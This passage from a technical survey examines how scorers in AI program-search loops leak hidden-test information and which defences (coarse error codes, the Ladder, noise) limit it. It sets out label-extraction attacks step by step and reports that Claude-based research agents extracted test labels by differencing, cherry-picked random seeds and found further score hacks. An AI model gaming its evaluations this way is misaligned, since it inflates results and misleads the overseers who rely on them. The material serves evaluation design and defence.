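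Limiting error reports to the exception type and location, as AgenticEvolve does, still shows the model where to look, but it lets through more information than eight codes would. A candidate with possible failures on 100 lines, each with ten exception types, could produce 1,000 different reports, or about 10 bits. Python programs can also define and name new exception types, so a scorer should replace any unfamiliar name with a generic one. The model does lose the explanation of the error. "KeyError, line 40" identifies the failed lookup but not the missing key, which may be the clue that the input contained an unexpected blank or a negative number.

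**Messages written by the scorer.** The scorer can check a candidate's output before grading it and return its own message describing any defect. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) recommends checking the shape, number and permitted range of the outputs this way, after a search exploited the same missing check in two different ways. These messages can be quite helpful, and the candidate writes no part of them as long as they quote nothing it returned. "Wrong number of values" is safer than "expected 20 values, got 37", because the candidate decides how many values to return.

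Error messages can be too general. In *Smoke test passes but fails normal*, posted on the data-science competition platform DrivenData, Ethan-Sinson asked about a submission that passed a small trial run and then failed with "IDs for submission are not correct". According to the reply, the rows could be in the wrong order, some could be missing, or there could be another cause. Separate messages for wrong order and missing rows would have helped while revealing very little about the test data.

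**Truncation.** Limiting the length of error text keeps long logs from filling the prompt, but it does little to protect the tests, since the 20 coin amounts fit in 79 characters. SR-Scientist, another system in the AgenticEvolve comparison, received only the last line of the error output. In a Python traceback, this usually removes the file paths but keeps the exception message, which the candidate program controls. There was little to leak to SR-Scientist's agent, because it already had the training data. Keeping only the last line also makes legitimate debugging harder, because it removes the chain of calls that led to the error.

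A model that cannot see its program's printed output cannot debug by printing intermediate values, which is one of the most common ways to find a logical error in a program that runs without crashing. In the bin-packing searches without experiments, 156 programs contained print statements, although the agents never saw the output. Withholding printed output is much less of a handicap for a model that can run its candidate program on its own data outside the scorer.

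**Running time and memory.** A candidate can also signal through its running time, by waiting. A scorer that reports times up to a minute in milliseconds has 60,000 possible values, or almost 16 bits, though random variation in running times makes part of that unusable. For an honest model, the useful information is usually mainly whether the program broke a limit. AIcrowd's *Troubleshooting*, a guide from another competition platform, describes score reports with separate fields for errors, an exhausted budget and exhausted time. If speed is the goal of the search, the running time is the score, so the designer can't withhold it in the same way.

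An exchange on AIcrowd's forum shows what can happen when even these simple facts are left out. The organisers of a competition had restricted logs to validation runs because other logs could leak data. Several participants then had submissions fail without any explanation, including felipe_b, who posted in the thread *Do you see submissions fail at the ranker after the last fix?* Another participant lost both of the last day's submissions before working out that the program had run out of GPU memory. An "out of memory" code would have saved both and disclosed almost nothing about the test data.

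Organisers of such competitions often answer requests for error details individually. In *Traceback*, Zhack (2023) asked the organisers of one competition for a "possibly redacted" traceback, and one of them sent the exact error messages privately. DrivenData's staff did the same for hl2659, whose log stopped at the command that started the program (*Pass smoke test but fail normal submission*). Individual replies are impractical for a search loop, which may produce hundreds of failures in a night.

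The organisers' other advice applies better to search loops. DrivenData's staff suggested enlarging the small trial dataset so that more errors would appear. In *Hidden dataset*, a discussion of a Kaggle competition with five submissions a day, an organiser conceded that the error messages were not always very helpful and recommended debugging on other data, but warned that conclusions might not transfer. A search loop can follow this advice by returning full error text from runs on visible tests and only an error code from runs on hidden ones. The visible runs must then have no access to the hidden data, because the full error text could reveal it. Bugs that appear only on the hidden tests remain hard to fix.

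### How much error text helps with repairs

The closest measurements come from code repair. In *FeedbackEval*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 572 faulty Python programs, each with one of six kinds of feedback. With test output (failing inputs, error traces and expected outputs), the models repaired 57.9% of the programs in one attempt, compared with 53.1% with a fixed message that the code was wrong and needed fixing. The models also received a description of what each program should do, so they had some information about the task even with the fixed message.

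The models also had three attempts, with new feedback of the same kind after each. The table gives the repair rates for each group of tasks, averaged over the five models.

| Tasks | Fixed message, 1 attempt | Test output, 1 attempt | Fixed message, 3 attempts | Test output, 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short functions) | 82.9% | 85.9% | 85.2% | 91.1% |
| CoderEval (functions from larger projects) | 36.1% | 41.4% | 40.4% | 49.1% |
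| SWE-bench Verified (real bug reports) | 44.8% | 50.3% | 49.4% | 56.8% |

After three attempts with the fixed message, the models scored within about a point of what they had reached after one round of test output, so withholding the details roughly tripled the number of attempts needed. The gap between the two kinds of feedback also widened between the first and third attempts, and each further attempt helped less, so a search with only the fixed message might never catch up on the harder tasks.

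These differences probably overstate the harm of withholding error text alone, because the test output in this experiment also included the failing inputs and the right answers. A scorer can filter the traces and still return a failing input from a visible test. In one example, a program passed too many arguments to a function. The model found the mistake when given the traceback but made only a superficial change when given the fixed message. An exception type and line number might have been enough, but Dai and colleagues did not test that combination.

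More text can also make repairs worse. Messages from pylint, a tool that inspects code without running it, led to a repair rate of 49.2%, lower than the rate with the fixed message. Pylint also reports style violations, and in the example with too many arguments, it flagged unused arguments. An earlier study, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), describes raw error messages as usually very high-level and of little help for repair, and adds a step in which a model writes feedback on the failure before the repair.

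*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the experiment on 394 of the Python tasks. Test output again did better than the fixed message, with 60.4% against 57.5% for GPT-4o and 66.6% against 62.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 50 Java programs with logical errors, GPT-4o-mini repaired 43 with the fixed message and 41 with test output, which is not a meaningful difference in so small a sample. The researchers suggest that the Java testing tool's terse failure messages may have given the model little information beyond the code itself. GPT-4o-mini had also inserted the errors, which may have made them easy for it to find.

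The same study included 50 Java programs that did not compile. The model repaired 47 with the compiler's messages and 46 with the fixed message. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark covering several programming languages, found that feedback raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by about five percentage points on average. It reports that compilation errors are often straightforward to fix given an explicit message, since many are missing imports or undeclared variables. It describes run-time errors as considerably harder to fix.

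Compiler messages are also among the safest to return. Compilation normally finishes before the candidate receives any test input, so the candidate has no test data to put in the messages. A scorer can return them almost in full if it removes the file paths and compiles the candidate without access to the test files.

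## Exact scores as a source of information about hidden tests

A scorer that withholds every input, expected output and error message can still reveal the answers to its hidden tests through the score. Suppose 20 hidden tests have yes-or-no answers and the scorer returns the number passed. One candidate answers "yes" to everything and passes 11 tests. The next answers "no" to test 1 and "yes" to the rest. If it passes 12, the right answer to test 1 is "no", and if it passes 10, the right answer is "yes".

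This method is called *differencing*. Repeating it for tests 2 to 19 brings the number of known answers to 19. The original count of 11 then determines the last answer, so 20 evaluations reveal the whole key.

An attacker can save evaluations by changing several answers at once. With five tests, four pass counts are enough:

| Answers to tests 1 to 5 | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes, yes, yes | 3 |
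| no, no, yes, no, yes | 4 |
| no, yes, no, no, yes | 2 |
| yes, no, no, no, yes | 4 |

Switching tests 1, 2 and 4 to "no" raised the count by one, so two of those three answers are "no". Switching tests 1, 3 and 4 lowered it by one, so only one of those is "no". Therefore test 2 is "no" and test 3 is "yes". The last row then shows that test 4 is "no", so test 1 is "yes", and the first row shows that test 5 is "yes". The same four submissions would identify any other key of five answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) reports that the number of exact counts needed for a key of $n$ answers grows only as $n/\log n$.

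### Random answers and a majority vote

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that doesn't single out any test. They wrote about machine-learning competitions, where participants submit lists of predicted labels and a public leaderboard shows the scores. The attacker needs no knowledge of the task:

1. Submit $k$ lists of random yes-or-no answers and record the scores.
2. Reverse every answer in each list that scored below half. A list with 480 of 1,000 answers right becomes a list with 520 right, and this takes no further evaluation.
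3. For each test, give the answer that the majority of the lists give.

The expected accuracy follows from a short calculation. With $n$ tests, a random list gets $n/2$ answers right on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$. Its distance from $n/2$, in whichever direction, averages $\sqrt{n/2\pi}$. After the reversals every list is at or above half, so the chance that a given list is right on a given test is

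$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}.$$

For 1,000 tests this is 51.3%, which is hardly better than guessing. But the majority vote adds up many such small advantages. If a right vote counts +1 and a wrong one −1, the sum of $k$ votes on one test has a mean of $k(2p-1) = k\sqrt{2/\pi n}$ and a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k}$. The majority is right when the sum is positive, and the probability of that is about

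$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 400$, the expression in brackets is 0.505 and the expected accuracy is about 69%.

| Random submissions, for 1,000 tests | Expected accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 400 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 79% |
| 4,000 | 94% |

The same answers would be right half the time on new questions, so 400 submissions inflate the held-out score by about 19 points. Picking the highest-scoring of the 400 lists without combining them would give only about 55%. Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them, so it uses only half the submissions and gives about 64% in this example.

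Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. Their simulation rounded scores to five decimals, as the leaderboard of the competition platform Kaggle did. The combined list scored well above chance on the 4,000 labels and at chance on the other 8,000, although the attack had no information about which labels counted. They proved that the inflation grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$.

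Feldman and colleagues improve the attack by weighting each list according to its exact score, and they point out that the result resembles boosting and other common ways of combining models. A search that merges its best-scoring candidates into one ensemble does something similar, even if nobody intends to cheat.

Candidates in a real search can also solve part of the task from the start, so the attack needs fewer evaluations. Suppose a program reliably passes 900 of 1,000 tests and can only guess on the 100 hard ones. The 900 add a constant to every score, so the attacker can subtract them and use the formula with $n = 100$. After 100 evaluations, the program would get about 79 of the hard tests right instead of 50, assuming it can recognise the hard inputs when it receives them.

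The attack is much less effective on tests with many possible answers. Feldman and colleagues show that the number of evaluations needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. They tried several attacks on ImageNet, a benchmark with 50,000 test photographs in 1,000 categories, starting from a model with about 75% accuracy. The best attack considered only the model's two most likely categories for each photograph and gained about 3 percentage points after 5,000 evaluations. Random guesses at the output of a function that counts the ways to pay an amount in coins would almost never be right, so the attack would fail there.

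### Scores that reveal several answers at once

A pass count weights all tests equally. Some other scores let a submission give each test a different weight, so a single number can reveal many answers. The best-studied example is log-loss, where a submission states a probability for each possible answer and the score is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities given to the right answers.

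Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, read off the answers with prime numbers. For five yes-or-no tests, the attacker gives "yes" the probabilities 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12. If the right answers are no, yes, yes, no, yes, the probabilities given to them multiply to

$$\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{5}{6}\cdot\frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{11}{12} = \frac{165}{6912},$$

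and the scorer returns a log-loss of 0.7470. The attacker converts this back into the product, multiplies by 6,912 and gets 165, up to a small rounding error. Since 165 is 3 × 5 × 11, the "yes" answers belong to the tests with the primes 3, 5 and 11. With unlimited precision one score would reveal a key of any length. At ordinary precision the attacker needs several scores, and Aggarwal and colleagues show that adding noise to the scores does not by itself stop the attack.

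*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) describes a similar attack in a real competition. The task was to sort 512 cervical scans into three categories, and participants could submit five times a day. Whitehill probed up to six scans per submission, assigned equal probabilities to the three categories for each scan he had not yet probed, and checked which of the 729 possible labelings of the six fitted the score. After 98 submissions he had all 512 labels, a perfect score and fourth place out of 848, without training a classifier. The final ranking used a larger test set, of which these scans made up 25%. He had no labels for the rest and dropped to 225th place.

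The same trick works for other scores that sum errors across tests, if the submission can make its error on each test a different size. A scorer that gives partial credit for near misses may therefore reveal more about the answers than one that only counts passes.

### Automated researchers that extracted labels

Language models have also used differencing on their own initiative. In a project at Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents an open research problem. A small, weak model labels some data, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The agents had to find a training method that makes the stronger model nearly as good as if it had learned from correct labels. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

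$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the trained model} - \text{accuracy of the weak model}}{\text{accuracy after training on correct labels} - \text{accuracy of the weak model}}$$

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and training on correct labels gives 80%, a method that reaches 75% has a score of 0.75.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in its own isolated workspace and shared findings and code with the others. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000.

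The researchers anticipated cheating, so they removed all training and test labels from the workspaces. An agent had to send its predictions to a remote interface, which returned the score. Agents could submit as often as they liked, and they had exact scores and full control over each predicted label, which is all that differencing requires.

According to Wen and colleagues, the agents estimated how uncertain they were about each test example and extracted the labels of the five most uncertain ones. To find each label, they submitted both possible values, left all other predictions unchanged, and kept the value that scored higher. Starting with the uncertain examples is efficient because learning a label already predicted with 90% confidence yields only about half a bit of information.

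Five labels cannot have inflated the score by much. On a test set of 1,000 examples, knowing five labels adds at most half a percentage point of accuracy, and about half of those guesses would have been right anyway. If the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is 20 points, the expected gain is only slightly more than 0.01 PGR. But the method would work just as well for 500 labels, and the interface did not prevent that.

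The agents also exploited the scores by choosing lucky random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, and models trained with different seeds usually differ slightly in accuracy by chance. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, picked the model with the best test score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the cycle.

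Other exploits did not depend on the scores, so coarser scores would not have prevented them. On a mathematics task, an agent found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. On a coding task, agents wrote and ran tests to find out which programs worked. They also identified which language model had written each program, because some models were right more often. Wen and colleagues say that none of them predicted these hacks, and that the agents found new ones after each patch.

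The 0.97 came from methods that work, although some of the gain was specific to the data and models the agents had practised on. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the team detected and disqualified hacked entries of this kind. The team also applied the agents' best method for the chat data to two other datasets, where it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, they found no significant improvement.

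### Limits on the number of submissions

Every attack on exact scores needs repeated submissions, but Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed the hacks only when the limit was very low, such as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. At any limit the researchers considered practical, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared. Wen and colleagues give no figures for this, so it is unclear how quickly the hacking fell as the limit tightened.

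Extracting five labels takes six submissions, one for the baseline and five for the changes. An agent with 50 submissions can easily spare six, but an agent with ten would have only four left for testing its actual ideas. A submission limit is more effective against the majority-vote attack, because ten random submissions on 1,000 yes-or-no tests raise the expected accuracy only to 53%.

Some recent benchmarks for coding agents have limits this low. *WildRoadBench* (2026), in which agents build systems that find road damage in aerial photographs, allows five submissions and returns only one number for each, although the scorer also computes results per image and per type of damage. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes a benchmark that has six hidden tests per problem, allows at most three submissions and returns only the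 number of tests passed. Three such counts give at most 8.4 bits of information about the hidden tests.

A search loop can rarely manage with only ten submissions, because each candidate it evaluates is a submission. AlphaEvolve's default of 100 candidates is ten times the limit that worked for Wen and colleagues. Low limits become more realistic when the model writing the programs can test them on its own data. In the bin-packing and scheduling searches by Peng and colleagues, agents that could run experiments matched the average final result of OpenEvolve's 180 iterations within 20 evaluations in five of six combinations of task and model. Those agents generated their own test instances from the task description, so most of their trial and error did not use the hidden tests.

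### Why hidden inputs are harder to reconstruct

In a competition, a participant can write down an answer for test 17, but a candidate program isn't given the test numbers, and it usually receives its inputs only after the model has finished writing it. Differencing then requires the program to pick out one test at run time. If the scorer runs all the tests in one process and in a fixed order, the program could count its calls and change its answer on the 17th. It could also use a hash function to turn each input into an apparently random number, and change its answer only when that number falls in a narrow range. If exactly one hidden input produces a number in that range, the change in the score reveals the answer to that test.

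The majority-vote attack doesn't require access to the test inputs. Feldman and colleagues note that attacks that treat each test separately are easy to carry out without it. Each of 400 candidate programs could use a different seed to turn its input into a pseudo-random "yes" or "no". The final program would compute all 400 answers to an input, reverse those from the low-scoring seeds and return the majority. It would reach about 69% on 1,000 hidden yes-or-no tests even though the model never received an input, but anyone who read the code would see at once that it does not attempt the task.

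Many program searches have no yes-or-no answers to extract, so their scores give the attacks much less usable information. In Peng and colleagues' bin-packing task, the scorer runs a packing rule on 100 hidden sequences of 120 items and returns a single number based on the total number of bins used. A change to the rule alters many placements in many sequences at once, and the score gives only the net effect. The scheduling task's score is an average over 50 simulations of a workshop, each with 2,000 recorded jobs. Neither task has an answer key that a candidate could copy, so an agent would have to reconstruct the hidden instances and then tune its program to them.

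In three analyses from these searches, agents tried to reconstruct the hidden instances from the returned metrics, either by trying random seeds or by decoding the reference rule that the scheduling scores use for comparison. All three attempts failed. One agent claimed to have found the seed that generated the hidden packing sequences, but only 1.1% of the item sizes it produced matched, when chance alone would match about 1.2% with 81 possible sizes.

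Peng and colleagues returned the metrics unrounded, so rounding did not cause these failures. The scores contain far too little information to determine the instances directly. The hidden packing set has 12,000 item sizes with 81 possible values each, or about 76,000 bits. A score stored as a 64-bit number carries at most 64 bits, so the 90 candidates of a full run yield at most 5,760 bits, and realistically far fewer.

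An agent could get around this limit by trying out seeds. A random-number generator with a 32-bit seed can produce only about four billion different test sets, and a few exact scores could in principle identify the right one. But the agent would also have to guess which generator the scorer used and in what order it drew the numbers. Any mistake produces entirely different sequences, and a wrong seed may still match a score by accident. Designers can easily prevent this kind of search by using a long random seed, or by generating the instances once and deleting the seed.

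Three failures by small, inexpensive models are weak evidence that reconstruction is impossible. The same kind of feedback let an agent find the missing frequency in the population equation, where only one number was unknown and each returned error could guide the next guess. Exact scores reveal the most when the hidden information is small and a candidate can vary one part of its guess at a time.

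### Hiding the scores from the prompt

A designer might use exact scores to select programs but hide them from the generating model. This makes it harder to deliberately infer hidden tests from differences between scores, but information still leaks because the model receives the programs that those scores selected.

Suppose four candidates would each pass 70% of all possible tests. On 100 hidden tests, their scores vary by luck with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so they might pass 66, 69, 71 and 75. The search software selects the candidate with 75 as the next parent, although its arbitrary choices just happen to suit these 100 tests. Showing the model this program instead of one of the other three gives it up to two bits of information about the tests.

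Two bits are negligible, but a search repeats the choice many times and each generation inherits the luck of the last. Suppose a program contains 20 arbitrary yes-or-no decisions, each of which affects one of 20 hidden tests and has no bearing on new tests. At the start 10 of them happen to be right. In each round the model reverses one decision at random, without any score, and the selection rule keeps the new version only if it passes more tests. When $j$ decisions are still wrong, a random change has a $j/20$ chance of correcting one, so the next improvement takes $20/j$ evaluations on average. The expected total is

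$$20\left(\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{9}+\cdots+\frac{1}{2}+1\right) \approx 59.$$

After about 59 evaluations, the program passes all 20 hidden tests and its code contains the complete answer key, but its performance on new tests has not changed. Differencing with visible pass counts would have taken 20 evaluations, so hiding the scores about tripled the number needed. A model that uses which version comes back as the parent could avoid this increase by changing the decisions in order and recovering one answer per round.

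This leak is large because each candidate inherits the results of earlier choices. Choosing once among 400 candidates written in advance carries at most 8.6 bits, whereas 400 successive choices between a parent and its child can carry up to 400. In theory, too, when someone fixes $k$ submissions before receiving any score, the largest error in their scores grows only as $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, compared with $\sqrt{k/n}$ when later submissions can depend on earlier scores. Wen and colleagues' agents moved from the first case to the second when they used the model with the luckiest seed to train the next generation.

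The leak can be small when each score averages over a lot of data. Peng and colleagues ran the final programs of their packing and scheduling searches on newly generated instances of the same kind. In 17 of 18 combinations of task, model and method, the programs did worse on average on the new instances than on the hidden ones used in the search. In bin packing, the programs used 3.4% to 6.3% more bins than a theoretical minimum on the hidden sequences, and this excess was 0.07 to 0.30 percentage points higher on the new ones. The best programs had improved on the starting rule by about 3 percentage points, so nearly all of that gain held on the new sequences.

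Part of this small gap may come from differences between the two sets of instances. Two packing rules that the searches had not produced also scored differently on the two sets. One scored 0.16 points better on the new sequences and the other 0.11 points worse. All the bin-packing results use the same two sets, so they are not independent confirmations. The generating models in these searches also received the scores, so the gap combines the effects of any information leaked through selection and through the prompt.

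## Rounding, thresholds and release only on improvement

Some kinds of coarse feedback protect hidden tests much better than others. A counting argument puts a number on the difference.

### Counting the possible histories

If a search runs for $k$ rounds and the scorer returns one of $m$ possible messages in each, there are at most $m^k$ sequences of messages. If the generating model's random choices are fixed in advance, each new candidate depends only on the messages so far. The search can therefore end in at most $m^k$ different candidates, and in principle someone could list them all before anyone draws the hidden tests.

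For any one candidate on that list, the hidden tests are a fair sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, its pass rate on $n$ random tests differs from its pass rate on all possible tests by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that this happens to at least one candidate on the list is at most $m^k$ times as large. Setting the product equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a limit on the held-out gap that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

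$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{k\ln m + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses the same reasoning to show that an analyst can safely reuse test data if all the earlier results fit into a few bits. The table gives the limit for 1,000 tests, 500 rounds and $\delta = 0.05$.

| What the scorer returns each round | Maximum information in 500 rounds | Limit on the gap |
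|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0.04 |
| Better than the best so far, or not | 500 bits | 0.42 |
| Pass rate rounded to the nearest 0.05 | about 2,200 bits | 0.87 |
| Exact pass count | about 5,000 bits | 1.3 |

A pass rate can't be off by more than 1, so the limit for exact counts guarantees nothing, and the limit for rounded scores is little better. Even with one bit of feedback per round, the limit allows a large error. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 after 500 one-bit messages, the scorer would need about 70,000 tests.

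The history has to include everything in the search that depends on the hidden scores, even the choice of parents. Suppose the model receives no scores, but the selection rule uses exact scores to pick each parent from an archive of up to 50 programs. Each choice of parent is then a message with 50 possible values, and the limit after 500 rounds is 0.99. To get the guarantee for coarse feedback, a designer must therefore select parents on the coarse scores too.

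The limit for one-bit feedback is not absurdly pessimistic. Suppose the hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers no program could predict. A model that can change one answer at a time learns one right answer per round from "better" or "not better". After 500 rounds it has those 500 answers right and gets about half of the others right, so it scores about 750 out of 1,000. Its accuracy on new questions would be 50%, so the gap is about 0.25.

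### Why rounding alone is weak

Rounding scores to the nearest 0.05 does not protect against differencing near a rounding boundary, even though a single answer changes the pass rate on 1,000 tests by only 0.001. A list with 524 right answers scores 0.50, and a list with 525 scores 0.55. An attacker who holds the first list can change any one answer and resubmit. If the score rises to 0.55, the new answer is right, and if it stays at 0.50, the old one was right.

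An attacker can also find a boundary easily. Starting with two lists that have different rounded scores, the attacker builds a third from the first half of one and the second half of the other. The third list's score must differ from that of at least one of the originals, so the attacker keeps that pair and repeats the process on the answers where they still differ. After about ten submissions, the attacker has two lists that differ in a single answer and lie on opposite sides of a boundary. From there, differencing works as fast as it does with exact scores.

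Rounding does little to stop the majority-vote attack unless the rounding is quite coarse. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when the scorer rounds scores to the nearest multiple of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.03 for $n = 1{,}000$ tests.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to close this gap. They state it in terms of errors, but for pass rates it works like this:

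1. Choose a step $\eta$, for example 0.05, and set the released score $R$ to minus infinity.
2. Run the new candidate on the hidden tests and compute its pass rate $s$.
3. If $s > R + \eta$, round $s$ to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and make that the new $R$.
4. Otherwise, leave $R$ as it is.
5. Return $R$ to the generating model, and go back to line 2 for the next candidate.

The table follows six candidates through the procedure with a step of 0.05.

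| Candidate | Pass rate | Pass rate needed | Returned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.612 | none | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.648 | above 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.655 | above 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.210 | above 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.690 | above 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.731 | above 0.70 | 0.75 |

The released scores don't show the model that candidate 5 was a real improvement or that candidate 4 did very badly. The released score can also be slightly too high, as it is for candidate 6, and the next candidate then has to pass more than 80% of the tests.

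The boundary attack now fails because an attacker can use each boundary only once. An attacker whose list has 550 right answers and a released score of 0.50 can still test single answers, since one more right answer triggers a release. But after that release, the next one requires more than 600 right answers.

With a step of 0.05 there are at most 20 releases, including the first. The released score never falls, so a history of 500 rounds is a non-decreasing sequence drawn from the 21 values between 0 and 1. There are at most

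$$\binom{520}{20} \approx 6\times10^{35}$$

such sequences, or about 119 bits' worth. Putting this number in place of $m^k$ gives a limit of 0.21 on the gap. That is half the limit for one-bit feedback, although a single release can carry more than one bit. What helps is that releases are rare.

Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, points out that the scorer can simply return the best pass rate so far, rounded to the step, with no separate margin. A candidate then has to beat the released score by only half a step, but the sequences of released scores still never decrease, so the limit is the same.

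### Choosing the step

A larger step allows fewer releases and so a smaller gap, but it also makes the released score less precise. According to Blum and Hardt's analysis, the released score can differ from the true pass rate of the best candidate so far by at most the gap plus one step. For 1,000 tests and 500 rounds:

| Step | Limit on the gap | Gap plus step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
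| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The best step for these numbers is between 0.05 and 0.10. In general, a step of $\eta$ allows about $1/\eta$ releases, and it takes about $\log k$ bits to specify when each one happened, so the gap is roughly $\sqrt{\log k/(\eta n)}$. The total error is smallest when the gap is about equal to $\eta$, which gives $\eta \approx (\log k/n)^{1/3}$.

That is why the Ladder's published error rate contains a cube root. The rates below are for leaderboard error, Blum and Hardt's term for the largest difference at any point in the search between the released score and the true score of the best candidate so far. They omit constant factors.

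| Method | Worst-case error | Tests needed to halve the error (ignoring logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder | $\left(\dfrac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$ | 8 times as many |
| Shaky Ladder | $\dfrac{\log(k)^{2/5}\,\log(kn)^{1/5}}{n^{2/5}}$ | 5.7 times as many |
| Lower limit for any method | $\left(\dfrac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/2}$ | 4 times as many |

The number of rounds appears only inside a logarithm, so a search can go from 500 rounds to 5,000 without losing much accuracy. Reducing the error takes many more tests, though. Zheng estimates that an error of 0.1 takes about 1,000 tests and an error of 0.01 about a million.

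### Adding noise to the Ladder

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) introduces the Shaky Ladder, a randomised version of the Ladder that adds noise to the comparison with the best score so far and to each score it releases. The noise matters because, as Hardt shows, a method's worst-case error cannot shrink faster than $n^{-1/3}$ if its released scores stay very close to the exact ones.

The proof suggests a practical attack on the original Ladder. The majority-vote attack normally stalls there because random guesses soon stop beating the best earlier guess by a full step. An attacker who can already solve some of the tests can avoid this by deliberately failing these easy tests at first, then solving a few more of them in each submission. Each submission then beats the last, so the scorer keeps releasing scores. The attacker subtracts the known contribution of the easy tests to see how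 well the random guesses did on the hard ones. This works until the easy tests run out, so a larger step allows fewer useful submissions.

In Hardt's simulations of a majority-vote attack, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{n}$ to the scores mostly neutralised the attack. For 1,000 tests, that standard deviation is 9.5 percentage points. Few changes to a program improve its pass rate by that much, so the noise would also hide most real improvements. With 100,000 tests, it would be just under one point, which is much more tolerable.

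### The parameter-free version

Since it is hard to choose a step in advance, Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin separately for each candidate. The scorer stores which tests the best candidate so far passed and compares the new candidate with it test by test. It computes the standard deviation $s$ of the differences across the $n$ tests and releases the new score only if the improvement exceeds $s/\sqrt{n}$. This is roughly a paired t-test at the 15% significance level. The released score is rounded to the nearest multiple of $1/n$, so for pass-or-fail tests it is exact.

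For such tests, if the two candidates disagree on $d$ tests, the new one's wins must exceed its losses by more than $\sqrt{d}$. With 100 disagreements, 56 wins and 44 losses are enough, but 55 and 45 are not. With two disagreements, winning both is enough.

Zheng's attack exploits the fact that small changes need to clear only a small margin. The attacker starts with a list that is half "yes" and half "no", then swaps one "yes" with one "no" in each submission. Whenever both swapped answers become right, the scorer releases a new score and the attacker learns two answers. Program search also mostly makes small edits to a good parent, so a fixed step is probably safer, though a bit arbitrary.

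Blum and Hardt's experiments all use the parameter-free version. In their simulated attack on 4,000 labels, the released score was inflated by no more than would be expected from the luckiest random submission. They also used the 1,785 valid submissions to a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality to recompute its leaderboard. The ranking hardly changed, and the few swaps among the top ten were not statistically significant. This suggests that the method preserves rankings, but it shows little about the effect on a search, because the participants had developed their entries with Kaggle's ordinary scores and the competition had seen little overfitting.

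### Parallel searches

The limits above assume that a single released score governs everything the attacker receives. In a competition, someone can register several accounts, each with its own best score, and use what one account learns to improve the submissions of another. Zheng extends the analysis to $M$ accounts and finds that the error limit grows to

$$\left(\frac{M\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

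If every submission comes from a new account, every score is that account's first, so the scorer releases all of them and the Ladder offers no protection beyond rounding.

Program searches can have the same problem without any deception, because many divide the work among islands that exchange programs. Suppose four islands run 125 rounds each on the same 1,000 hidden tests, and each has its own Ladder with a step of 0.05. The limit on the gap then rises from 0.21 to 0.34. Restarting a stalled search with a fresh Ladder has a similar effect. Keeping one released score for all islands and restarts fixes this, but an island that has fallen behind then receives no feedback until it overtakes the leader.

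Comparisons between two candidates need a margin too. Zheng describes an attack on a leaderboard that shows exact ranks but no scores. The attacker submits a list of answers from one account, then uses a second account to submit the same list with one answer changed. The attacker then copies the leading list to the account that is behind and changes an untried answer, repeating this until that account moves ahead. The accounts overtake each other one right answer at a time until one has a perfect score. The attack fails if the scorer reports nearly equal candidates as tied.

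### The step-forward attack and LadderBoot

With few tests, even a single Ladder can leak a lot of information. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) addresses biomedical competitions, which may have data on only a few hundred patients. It uses the parameter-free Ladder with an adjustable significance level $\alpha$, where a smaller $\alpha$ requires a larger improvement. The task was to predict a number, such as a cognitive test score, from many measured features.

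Their step-forward attack builds a model one feature at a time:

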